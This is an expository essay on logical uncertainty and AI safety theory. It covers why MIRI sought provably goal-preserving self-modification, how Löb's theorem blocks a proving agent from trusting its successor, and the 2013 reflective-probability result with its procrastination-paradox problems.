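# Logical uncertainty and logical induction: from proof to probability in AI safety theory

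## Why proof was wanted, and why a proving agent could not trust its successor

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. Someone who has the full text of a computer program and knows its input may still not know what it will print, because they have not spent the time to work it out. A mathematician is in much the same position with an open conjecture. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance. In 2016, five researchers published a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which they called logical induction. They were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. Since 2024, separate proposals under the name guaranteed-safe AI have aimed for AI systems with a proven upper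 limit on the probability that they do harm. The two bodies of work share vocabulary, but it is less clear how far the older one anticipated the newer.

MIRI's researchers originally hoped for an AI that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the new version would keep its goals. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 turned out to be an obstacle, and the researchers later turned to probabilities, partly to get around it.

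### Errors that compound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was thinking about a program with access to its own source code. Such a program could make itself faster or better at planning, use the improved version to find further improvements, and repeat this many times. The code would also determine the program's goals. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that access to the code gives the program no motive to change those goals. A person who does not want to murder would refuse a pill that made murder enjoyable, and a program that judges each rewrite by its present goals would likewise reject one that replaced them. But a rewrite could still damage the goals by accident, and the damaged version would then use its damaged goals to choose the next rewrite.

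An agent that rewrites itself many times needs a very small chance of error at each rewrite. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of causing damage, the chance of coming through 100 rewrites intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of coming through 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. To keep the total chance of failure under 1%, the chance of failure at each rewrite can be at most about 1 in 10⁸ for a million rewrites, or 1 in 10¹¹ for a billion. Testing falls far short of establishing such low rates. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10⁸ with 95% confidence takes around 300 million trial rewrites without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites.

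Proof looked like the exception. The clearest statement of the idea is in a mailing-list comment that Yudkowsky wrote in September 2005. It is quoted in a footnote to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. Yudkowsky granted that a proof is not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. He valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten: "There are no independent sources of failure." In the 2006 chapter he made the same point with computer chips. Engineers who must get 155 million transistors right, and cannot issue a patch afterwards, use formal proofs that people guide and machines check. Machines do the checking because a person reading ten billion steps would miss something. Yudkowsky conceded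 that the theorem provers of the day could not verify a whole chip on their own.

The compounding arithmetic assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every rewrite and that failures are independent. Neither assumption is obviously right. A system that gets better at checking its own changes might have a smaller chance of failure each time. If the chances were 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on, the total over infinitely many rewrites would be only about 1.1%. And if errors share a cause, such as a single misconception that spoils either every rewrite or none, a million rewrites are hardly riskier than one. It is also unclear why a system would need a million rewrites, when people reach their level of intelligence without any.

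So the argument doesn't show that proof is necessary, because a self-rewriting system only needs the failure chances of all its rewrites to add up to a small total. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008, in another passage that Muehlhauser collected, that he could see only one way to aim precisely enough, which was a mind whose modifications to itself are provably correct or at least provably not catastrophic. He did not show that other ways were impossible. Still, given the two assumptions, proof is attractive because it turns many independent risks into one shared risk. Every rewrite that passes is fine if the axioms are true and the checker works, and if not, they are all suspect, but the system runs that risk once rather than a million times.

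### How much a proof was meant to guarantee

Muehlhauser used examples from cryptography to discuss the size of that one shared risk. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption scheme could also factor a certain large number into primes, and cryptographers came to call such schemes "provably secure". The scheme's security still depends on factoring being hard, which cryptographers assume but nobody has proved. The proof also covers only the attacks that the formal definition of security describes. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the scheme would be much easier to break for an adversary who could trick a user into decrypting a message of the adversary's choosing. Attackers can also learn secrets from a computer's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation without solving the underlying mathematical problem. Sometimes the proof itself contains an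 error, as happened with a digital signature scheme published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. In 2009 another team showed that anybody could easily break it.

Muehlhauser applied two of these limits to AI. Nobody can be fully certain that a formal specification of "friendliness" (MIRI's word at the time for an AI whose goals are good for people) captures everything people care about, or that the formal reasoning is free of mistakes. He thought specification was much harder for friendliness than for security, because it involves a good deal of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. He also understood Yudkowsky to want proofs about the program's internal structure rather than about what it would do in the physical world. MIRI did not expect to verify an entire system, and perhaps only a top control layer would be designed for formal proof.

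Muehlhauser therefore claimed only that proof gives more confidence than one could otherwise have, all else equal. He then summed up MIRI's message more strongly, predicting that an AI its makers have proved correct might work and that one they have not proved correct definitely won't. The post gives many examples to support the "might" but very little to support the "definitely won't", which depends on the compounding argument and so has the same gaps.

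Errors in proofs matter more here than in most of mathematics because the failure probabilities involved are so small. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that proofs are unreliable in practice, which limits how confident anyone can be in a conclusion that depends on one. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a proof is flawed, the proof cannot by itself support a claim that the failure rate is 1 in 10⁸. Machine checking presumably raises that limit a lot, but it doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

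The discussion so far concerns how much a proof would be worth if the AI had one. In 2012 and 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found at MIRI that no such proof exists for the most natural kind of self-rewriting agent.

### What a theory can prove about itself

A formal theory consists of a precisely defined language, a list of sentences accepted as true without proof (the axioms), and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, since a consistent theory can prove false sentences,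 and Yudkowsky's remark about long proofs requires soundness rather than just consistency.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory of arithmetic can describe its own proofs. He assigned a code number to every sentence and proof, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking a proof is then a calculation on code numbers, and "the sentence φ has a proof" becomes a claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. Logicians abbreviate this claim as □φ. The same coding makes self-reference possible. For any property the language can express, there is a sentence S for which the theory proves that S holds exactly when S's code number has the property.

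Alfred Tarski concluded in 1933 that a language of this kind cannot define its own truth, a result known as his undefinability theorem. If some formula in the language picked out exactly the code numbers of its true sentences, Gödel's construction would yield a sentence that holds exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. Talking about truth in one language therefore requires a richer language. Provability causes no such paradox, because a sentence can be true without having a proof. In a consistent theory, a sentence that holds exactly when it has no proof is an example.

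Anyone who relies on a theory believes that what it proves is so. Can the theory prove as much? For a given sentence φ, the belief comes out as □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ". Löb's theorem is that a theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ outright. The argument is short:

1. By self-reference there is a sentence ψ for which the theory proves that ψ holds exactly when □ψ → φ holds.
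2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the theory can prove □ψ, by checking that proof, and it can also prove □ψ → φ, by step 1. Together these give a proof of φ. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Now assume that the theory proves □φ → φ. With step 2, it proves □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1, that is the same as proving ψ. So ψ has a proof, and the theory can prove □ψ.
5. From □ψ and □ψ → φ the theory proves φ.

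When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a theory able to prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this sort therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result. A theory that could prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ" for every sentence φ would prove every sentence, including false ones.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked out what this means for a self-modifying agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles", as LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines the term, when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in a repeating pattern. Rewriting one's own code and building a new agent are equivalent for this purpose, so both can be described as a parent creating a successor.

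The parent has a goal, G, and reasons in a theory, T. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. The successor has the same goal and theory and follows the same rule, but it may be faster or better at finding proofs, which makes the problem hard. If the parent could work out everything the successor would do, it could check each action itself, but then there would be little point in building the successor. The parent therefore has to approve the successor based on general facts about its design. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this requirement after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked that it is hard to write characters cleverer than their author.

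The parent's attempt at approval runs as follows:

1. Switching on the successor is an action, so the parent's rule demands a proof in T that switching it on leads to G.
2. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that, whatever action c the successor takes, it will first have found a proof in T that c leads to G. In symbols, the parent knows □(c → G).
3. What the parent needs is c → G itself. To get there it must prove □(c → G) → (c → G), and it must do so for every c the successor might choose, because it does not know which one that will be.
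4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for those actions about which T already proves c → G. If T proved it for all actions, T would prove that every action leads to G, wiping the successor's own memory included. A sound theory proves no such thing, so step 3 fails and the parent may not switch the successor on.

The parent cannot accept the successor's proofs in general and in advance, even though nothing is wrong with the successor. It would act without hesitation on any one of those proofs if it had found the proof itself.

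A parent can approve a successor that uses T if the parent itself reasons in a stronger theory, T₁, made of T and extra axioms to the effect that whatever T proves is true. These axioms supply the implication missing at step 3. But the successor, like the original parent, cannot approve another agent that uses T, so it has to build one with a weaker theory. If the first agent starts with a hundred layers of such axioms, the line lasts a hundred generations, each able to prove less than the one before. An agent that rewrote itself to become more capable would give up axioms each time.

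Giving the parent infinitely many layers does not help either. Löb's theorem also applies to the combined theory, so the successor must use a particular finite layer. Each later successor must then use a lower one, until none remain.

MIRI built a working version of one such tower in 2015, when Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented it in HOL, a system in which a computer checks proofs in higher-order logic. Their motivating example was an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The construction relies on inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. An external referee explains in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that if *n* inaccessible cardinals are enough to prove a formula inside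 the copy of HOL that the system reasons about, the formula also holds outside it, provided that *n* + 1 of them exist. Each layer of trust therefore requires one more inaccessible cardinal. The referee thought this was the first demonstration of arbitrarily deep towers in a general-purpose mechanised logic, but noted that nobody had yet used it on an actual self-updating program.

### Whether the obstacle reaches systems that do not prove things

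Practical AI systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, so it is fair to ask why these problems matter. The question came up in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. One of its internal reviewers took MIRI's position to be that the most natural approaches to robust reasoning will resemble logical reasoning closely enough that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical robust reasoners. The wording is the reviewer's, and MIRI did not accept it.

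Nate Soares, who ran MIRI by then, replied point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He wrote that the sentence "doesn't quite capture the thought process", and that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do. He said that advanced AI will almost certainly not be logic-based. He used logic because it is the main mathematical tool for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7". Any generally capable system will have to reason about more consequences than it has time to work out, and he wanted a theory of how to do that well. He expected such a theory to make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in a principled way.

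The reviewer also thought the trouble with self-reference would probably vanish for a reasoner that uses probabilities and judges its own reliability by the kind of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed, and remarked that people manage to more or less trust themselves most of the time. He thought they disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to make a system smarter than people safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

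Another internal reviewer proposed to sidestep the obstacle by adding enough layers of axioms for any finite number of generations, or by giving the agent a modular structure in which it could improve some parts while those parts kept certain weaker properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it does not help. He agreed that adding finitely many layers helps in a sense, but wrote that nobody at MIRI was imagining arithmetical agents held back only by a reluctance to pick a large number of layers. He saw the obstacle as a sign that the best available models of abstract reasoning cannot handle reasoning about themselves, and he hoped to learn something about the underlying fault by studying it.

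Soares's reply to the objection that real systems will run on heuristics is the part of his argument most open to dispute. He argued that if the heuristics approximate something that would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either, and that self-reference also causes trouble in systems that aren't based on logic. This is right but insufficient, because it assumes that the heuristics approximate a reasoner with the proving agent's defect, which the reviewers doubted. The reviewers' example of humans is not decisive either. People trust themselves tolerably well over a lifetime, but they never edit their own brains, so their example is weak evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 10⁸ per rewrite.

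By 2016, neither party held that practical AI systems would run into Löb's theorem as such. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noting as early as 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents do trust their successors. Anyone trying to show this would first have to say what it means to assign a probability to a logical statement.

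### Two kinds of not knowing

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which only observation can reduce. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and they have not worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which they could resolve by thinking for longer, because the answer follows from things they already know.

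Most real uncertainty is a mixture of empirical and logical uncertainty. A weather forecaster lacks some measurements of the atmosphere, and even with complete measurements could not work out by hand what the equations imply for tomorrow. Soares went further and suggested that uncertainty about the physical world consists of logical uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail and uncertainty about where in the universe one is. The distinction between empirical and logical uncertainty does not depend on this philosophical proposal.

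Probability theory handles the coin well, since Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising a probability after an observation. It cannot handle the digit, for a reason that Garrabrant and colleagues trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose φ is true. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, because a long enough calculation proves φ from the axioms, with or without that premise. So φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which makes it certain. If φ is false, the same reasoning makes its negation certain. Either way, the laws permit only a probability of 0 or 1, not the 10% that a sensible person would assign before computing the digit.

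This is because standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that the axioms of probability do not force this assumption, because one can always define a distribution over two variables named "φ" and "not φ" and let them vary independently. Soares conceded the point but replied that the names in such a distribution are only labels, so it does not help with reasoning about logical claims. Probabilities that fully respect the logical relations between sentences, which logicians call coherent, do imply omniscience. Anyone who wants to assign the digit a probability of 10% therefore has to give up some coherence and specify how much and where.

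The parent agent faces the same difficulty. It has the successor's source code, but it does not know the successor's future inputs or the result of a computation too long for it to run. If the parent's probabilities were coherent, it would already be certain of every theorem the successor will ever prove, and the question of trust would hardly come up. A parent with limited time needs probabilities that are meaningful before the computation finishes. If those probabilities are to cover the reliability of its own reasoning and that of a successor built like it, some of them must be about the parent's own probabilities, which brings back the self-reference that Tarski and Löb had shown to be dangerous.

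## The 2013 result: a probability that can describe itself

Tarski's theorem prevents an expressive language from defining its own truth. Such a language can still contain its own probabilities, as long as its statements about them are allowed to be very slightly imprecise. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, proved this with Yudkowsky and with Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both then at Google. They circulated a draft of their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, in March 2013.

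Logicians usually respond to Tarski's theorem either by discussing truth in a richer language or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. It quotes the four researchers' complaint that, under the second approach, the language cannot express that a given sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many such sentences there are. Many useful claims that a system might make about itself are then undefined along with the paradoxes. Probabilities preserve more information, since a sentence that cannot consistently be true or false may still have a probability of 0.3.

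Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop. He and the other three spent most of the week proving that successive versions were either contradictory or useless to a self-modifying agent. A day after the workshop was due to end, they reached a version that seemed to work. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) reports that they developed it at further workshops and that Christiano presented it at Harvard in October. Meanwhile, readers of the draft had found an error in the statement of its main theorem. As stated, the theorem was trivial because it covered only sentences that do not mention probability, but the proof established the stronger claim for all sentences.

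### Probabilities over every sentence

Christiano and colleagues start with a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, whose language can express statements about whole numbers and fractions. They add a symbol P, which takes the code number of a sentence and stands for a number. The larger language contains sentences such as "P(φ) < 0.3", as well as sentences about the probabilities of those sentences. They want to find a function, also called P, that gives every sentence of the larger language a number between 0 and 1 and fits the meaning of the sentences containing the symbol P. P is the symbol when it appears in a sentence inside quotation marks, and the function when it appears outside them.

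The function has to be coherent. A model of the language is a complete imagined situation in which every sentence is either true or false, and P is coherent if there is some way of spreading a total weight of 1 over models so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. This amounts to three rules, if sentences that are logically equivalent always get the same probability:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.
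- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.

The rules are enough because any P that satisfies them can be used to generate models at random. The procedure goes through a list of all sentences. At each sentence that its earlier choices have not settled, it accepts either the sentence, with the probability that P gives it conditional on those choices, or its negation. A sentence that contradicts the earlier choices has conditional probability 0, so the procedure never accepts a contradiction. In the limit it settles every sentence, and it accepts φ with probability P(φ).

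P must also give probability 1 to everything that T proves, however long the proof. P is therefore logically omniscient about T, including the digits of π, and uncertain only about sentences that T neither proves nor disproves. The 2013 result addresses self-reference but not the problem of limited thinking time.

### The reflection principle and the liar

Christiano and colleagues connect the symbol to the function by a condition now called probabilistic reflection. For every sentence φ of the larger language and all fractions a and b:

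if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, for example, then P gives probability 1 to "0.69 < P(φ) < 0.71" and to the same claim with any narrower margins around 0.7. Something close to the converse follows. If P gives "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" any probability above 0, then that sentence is true. If P(φ) were below a, the principle would give "P(φ) < a" probability 1, so "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" would have probability 0. The same argument rules out a value above b.

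The test case is a probabilistic version of the liar paradox. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence G such that T proves that G holds exactly when P(G) < 1/2. Because T proves this equivalence, G and "P(G) < 1/2" must have the same probability.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. It then lies between −1 and 1/2, so by the principle "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 1. But then G also has probability 1, which is not below 1/2.
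2. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. It then lies between 1/2 and 2, so "P(G) > 1/2" has probability 1 and "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 0. But then G also has probability 0, which is not above 1/2.
3. The only value left is P(G) = 1/2, and then "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 1/2 too. The principle does not forbid this. It applies only when P(G) lies strictly between a and b, and 1/2 does not lie strictly between −1 and 1/2, or between 1/2 and 2. It does apply to 0.499 and 0.501, so P gives probability 1 to "0.499 < P(G) < 0.501".

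If the principle used ≤ in place of <, step 3 would fail. Setting both a and b to 1/2 would force P to give probability 1 to "P(G) = 1/2". Then "P(G) < 1/2", and therefore G, would have probability 0, contradicting P(G) = 1/2. The same contradiction would arise if P had to give probability 0 to every false sentence about its own values, because "P(G) < 1/2" is false when P(G) is exactly 1/2. So P can place its own value within any positive margin, but it has to divide its probability between the value being below 1/2 and not below it.

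Assumptions much weaker than coherence already rule out exact self-knowledge. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal set of axioms becomes inconsistent when we add the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that it has probability 1. The proof uses a sentence λ that is true exactly when λ does not have probability 1. If λ had probability 1, then by the added rule "λ has probability 1" would too. That sentence implies that λ is false, so the negation of λ would also have probability 1, which is impossible. Therefore λ does not have probability 1, which makes λ true. The axioms thus prove λ, and since everything they prove has probability 1, λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

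Under the 2013 principle, P(λ) = 1, because the argument in step 1 would push any lower value up to 1. Since λ is equivalent to "P(λ) < 1", P assigns probability 1 to that sentence too, which is a false statement about P itself. The error is smaller than any fraction one could name, because P also assigns probability 1 to "P(λ) > 0.999" and to every similar sentence with more nines. An error that small would hardly matter for most purposes, but it causes trouble for agents that act on certainty.

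### Why such a probability exists

The argument about G shows what P(G) must be if a suitable P exists, but it does not show that one function can satisfy the principle for infinitely many sentences at once, many of which refer to one another. Christiano and colleagues used a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a function exists. John Nash had used Kakutani's theorem to show that games have equilibria.

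The candidates are all the coherent probability assignments that give T's theorems probability 1. The map f sends each candidate P to the set of candidates that give probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of P's values. These are the candidates that describe P correctly. P need not belong to f(P), but if it does, it describes itself correctly, which is exactly the reflection principle.

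Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a candidate exists if several conditions hold:

- The candidates form a non-empty set that contains all averages and limits of its members and is compact, roughly meaning that a sequence of candidates cannot run off without approaching one of them. Compactness holds because every probability lies between 0 and 1.
- For each P, the set f(P) is non-empty. T has no axioms about the symbol P, so one can interpret the symbol as having whatever values the list calls for.
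- The set f(P) contains all averages of its members. If two assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does their average.
- The map has no gaps at its limits. Suppose candidates P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on describe them correctly and approach Q. Then Q must describe P correctly.

The last condition depends on the intervals being open. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. The corresponding Qₙ therefore give "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does Q. With closed intervals, Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above without ever entering the interval, and the Qₙ could then all give the sentence probability 0.

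If a candidate gives G a probability below 1/2, every assignment that describes the candidate correctly gives G probability 1. If the candidate's value is above 1/2, every such assignment gives G probability 0. A map that jumped from 1 to 0 would have no fixed point. At exactly 1/2, however, the list does not determine whether the value is below 1/2, so a correct description may give G any probability from 0 to 1. The graph for G alone therefore has a vertical line at 1/2 that joins the two halves and crosses the line where output equals input at height 1/2.

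The proof shows that some P exists but gives no way to find one, and there are many. For example, if a sentence H holds exactly when P(H) > 1/2, the principle allows P(H) to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the construction does not determine which. qmaurmann (2014), a blogger who had hosted a Seattle workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, examined sentences of this kind while trying to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The ordinary theorem implies that a sentence that holds exactly when it has a proof always has one. If probability 1 behaved in the same way, P(H) could not be 0.

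No algorithm can compute P either, even roughly. Suppose one could compute P(φ) to within 1/4 for every sentence φ. T's theorems have probability 1 and the sentences T refutes have probability 0, so the algorithm could sort all sentences into two groups, with the theorems in one and the refutable sentences in the other. A standard theorem of logic rules this out for any consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic. This impossibility follows from coherence and certainty about T's theorems alone, without using reflection. The logical induction algorithm of 2016 is computable because its probabilities become coherent only in the limit.

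Probabilities tied more closely to arithmetic face a stricter limit. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed probabilities that assign 1 to every sentence of arithmetic that is true of the ordinary whole numbers and 0 to every false one. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) points out that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability, since "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Christiano and colleagues avoid this because their P only has to assign probability 1 to what T proves.

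But P must then give weight to nonstandard models, which contain extra "whole numbers" larger than 1, 2, 3 and all the rest. Half the weight goes to models in which P(G) is below 1/2, and in nearly all of these it is above 0.49, above 0.499 and so on. The gap between P(G) and 1/2 is therefore positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, and only a nonstandard model can contain such a gap.

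### Whether an agent could use it to trust a successor

MIRI had been looking for a way around the Löbian obstacle, but the four researchers did not claim to have found one. They still needed a version of P that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. No computer can run P itself, as the sorting argument shows. A separate question is whether an agent that could somehow consult P would be able to trust a successor that also consults it.

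It would know the successor's probability for any given sentence to any precision it liked, because the successor's probabilities would be its own. But it would not be certain that P obeys the reflection principle. Suppose P gave probability 1 to the principle and to the basic facts about its own coherence. P would then give probability 1 to each step of the argument about G, including the conclusion that P(G) is exactly 1/2. It would therefore have to give probability 0 to "P(G) < 1/2", and so to G, which contradicts P(G) being 1/2. So P obeys the principle without assigning it probability 1. The parent agent has a similar problem, because there too a general statement is true but the reasoner it describes can't establish it.

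A reader of the draft pointed out a further problem, which affects ordinary decisions. Suppose option A pays 10 if G′ is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. The sentence G′ holds exactly when P(G′) < 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and A ought to be worth 9. Now suppose P assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. To value A, the agent calculates how likely G′ would be if it chose A, dividing the probability of "G′ is true and I choose A" by the probability of "I choose A". Both are 0, but the reflection principle ensures only that the agent places each of them within a tiny margin of 0, and the ratio of two tiny quantities can be anything. If the agent happens to believe that the ratio is close to 1, A looks almost worthless, so the agent chooses B and P's prediction is correct.

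The most serious difficulty came from a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. Infinitely many agents, one for each whole number, share a button. Each agent wants the button to be pressed eventually and does not care who presses it. Each presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. Suppose every agent also trusts the next one's proofs. An agent can then argue that the next agent will either press the button or have proved that a later one will. In both cases the button gets pressed, so the agent does not press it. Every agent argues the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

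Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong turned the paradox into a theorem, which Yudkowsky wrote up after a MIRI workshop in December 2013. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. In such a model it can be true that somebody presses the button, but at a step that comes after every ordinary step 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theories may be consistent, but they are wrong about the whole numbers as people ordinarily understand them.

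The 2013 probabilities fail in much the same way. Let agent n press the button exactly when P gives a probability below 1 to the sentence Eₙ, "some agent after n presses it".

1. Suppose P(Eₙ) is below 1 for some n. If some agent after n + 1 presses the button, then some agent after n does, so P(Eₙ₊₁) is no higher than P(Eₙ) and is also below 1.
2. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to "P(Eₙ₊₁) < 1". This is the condition under which agent n + 1 presses, so P gives probability 1 to "agent n + 1 presses the button".
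3. But agent n + 1 comes after n, so P(Eₙ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Eₙ) is 1 for every n. Each agent consults P, learns that somebody later is certain to press the button, and does nothing.

The problem persists when the agents require less than complete certainty, so the cause isn't just that certainty leaves no room for P's known infinitesimal errors about itself. If each agent holds off whenever the probability is at least 0.99, the same three steps show that P(Eₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, and again nobody presses the button. When these probabilities are strictly above 0.99, P is certain, for every agent one could name, that it does not press, yet P still gives a probability of at least 0.99 to the claim that some agent does.

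How much this matters for a real system is debatable. With a finite line of agents the paradox disappears, because the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button, and the earlier agents can count on that. It may also disappear if the agents give less weight to outcomes further in the future, although that would need a separate proof. Many sensible methods of reasoning give bad answers to problems with infinitely many steps, and some readers thought it unreasonable to demand otherwise. MIRI's researchers cared about the infinite case because they wanted a rule that every generation could pass on to the next without weakening it. By that standard, the 2013 logic gives an agent too much confidence in its successors. Unlike the proving agent, an agent that uses this logic is willing to build a successor, but it may leave its successors a task that none of them will ever do.

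### Keeping introspection exact

Christiano and colleagues kept coherence and gave up exact self-knowledge. Philosophers who worked on self-referential probability at around the same time considered other trades.

Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that sentences like G count against the requirement of coherence itself. The problem can be illustrated by scoring an agent's probabilities for accuracy. The score for each sentence is the squared difference between the agent's probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and a lower total is better. Let G be true exactly when the agent's probability for G is below 1/2. A coherent agent does best by giving both G and its negation probability 1/2. G is then false, because 1/2 is not below 1/2, and the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that gives G probability 1/2 and its negation probability 1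 scores only 0.25. This second agent is incoherent, because its probabilities add up to 1.5, but it is more accurate than any coherent agent could be.

Caie's argument is reasonable if the purpose of probabilities is accuracy. The incoherent agent also knows that G is false, which the coherent agent does not. But the incoherent agent would pay 1.50 for two tickets that together are certain to pay exactly 1, one paying 1 if G is true and the other paying 1 if G is false. The scoring method is also open to question, because it ranks probabilities by how well they fit a fact that those probabilities bring about. An agent could therefore improve its score by adopting whichever beliefs make the facts easy to match. Catrin Campbell-Moore disputed Caie's conclusion in the same journal in 2015.

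Campbell-Moore's own proposal, in *How to express selfreferential probability*, drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. It adapts a construction that the philosopher Saul Kripke devised for truth. The construction starts from a collection of possible worlds, each with the probabilities that an agent in that world gives to the others. At first, sentences about truth and probability are not settled as true or false. Each stage settles the sentences whose truth or falsity follows from what is already settled. For example, once the worlds where φ is settled as true carry at least 0.7 of the agent's probability, the next stage can settle "the probability of φ is at least 0.7" as true. Ordinary sentences eventually get ordinary probabilities. Sentences like G may never be settled, and for some of them the construction shows only that the probability is at least 0 and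 at most 1.

Her approach lets the agent know its own probabilities exactly, but it changes how the principle is stated. Following the philosopher Johannes Stern's work on necessity, Campbell-Moore argues for using a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. Under the restated principle, if it is *true* that the agent gives φ a probability of at least r, then the agent is certain that this is true. G no longer causes a contradiction, because the claim that its probability is at least 1/2 is neither true nor false, so the principle does not apply.

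This is a version of the approach that Christiano and colleagues had found unsatisfying, and part of their complaint still applies, since the construction puts no limit on how many sentences remain unsettled. A range of probabilities carries more information than "undefined", though. Campbell-Moore also developed a variant that represents an agent's beliefs as a set of probability functions. In another variant she kept classical logic and ordinary probabilities, but this produces an endless sequence of interpretations of the probability symbol, and it is hard to say which is correct. She did not intend any of this as a design for a machine. Her axioms for the Kripkean version are complete only with the ω-rule, which derives a claim about all whole numbers from infinitely many premises, one for each number.

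## Earlier attempts to give unproved statements a probability

The 2013 probabilities describe themselves almost exactly, but they give every theorem probability 1, so they don't help a reasoner that hasn't found the proofs yet. Philosophers had known about this defect of probability theory for decades and call it the problem of logical omniscience.

The rule responsible is that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, which Hosni and Landes list as a standard axiom in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (2023). Being less sure of the axioms of arithmetic hardly helps. Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, where a sentence's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains this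 result. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of seven axioms must therefore be at least 99.3% sure of everything that follows from them, however long the shortest proof is, because the limit depends only on the premises.

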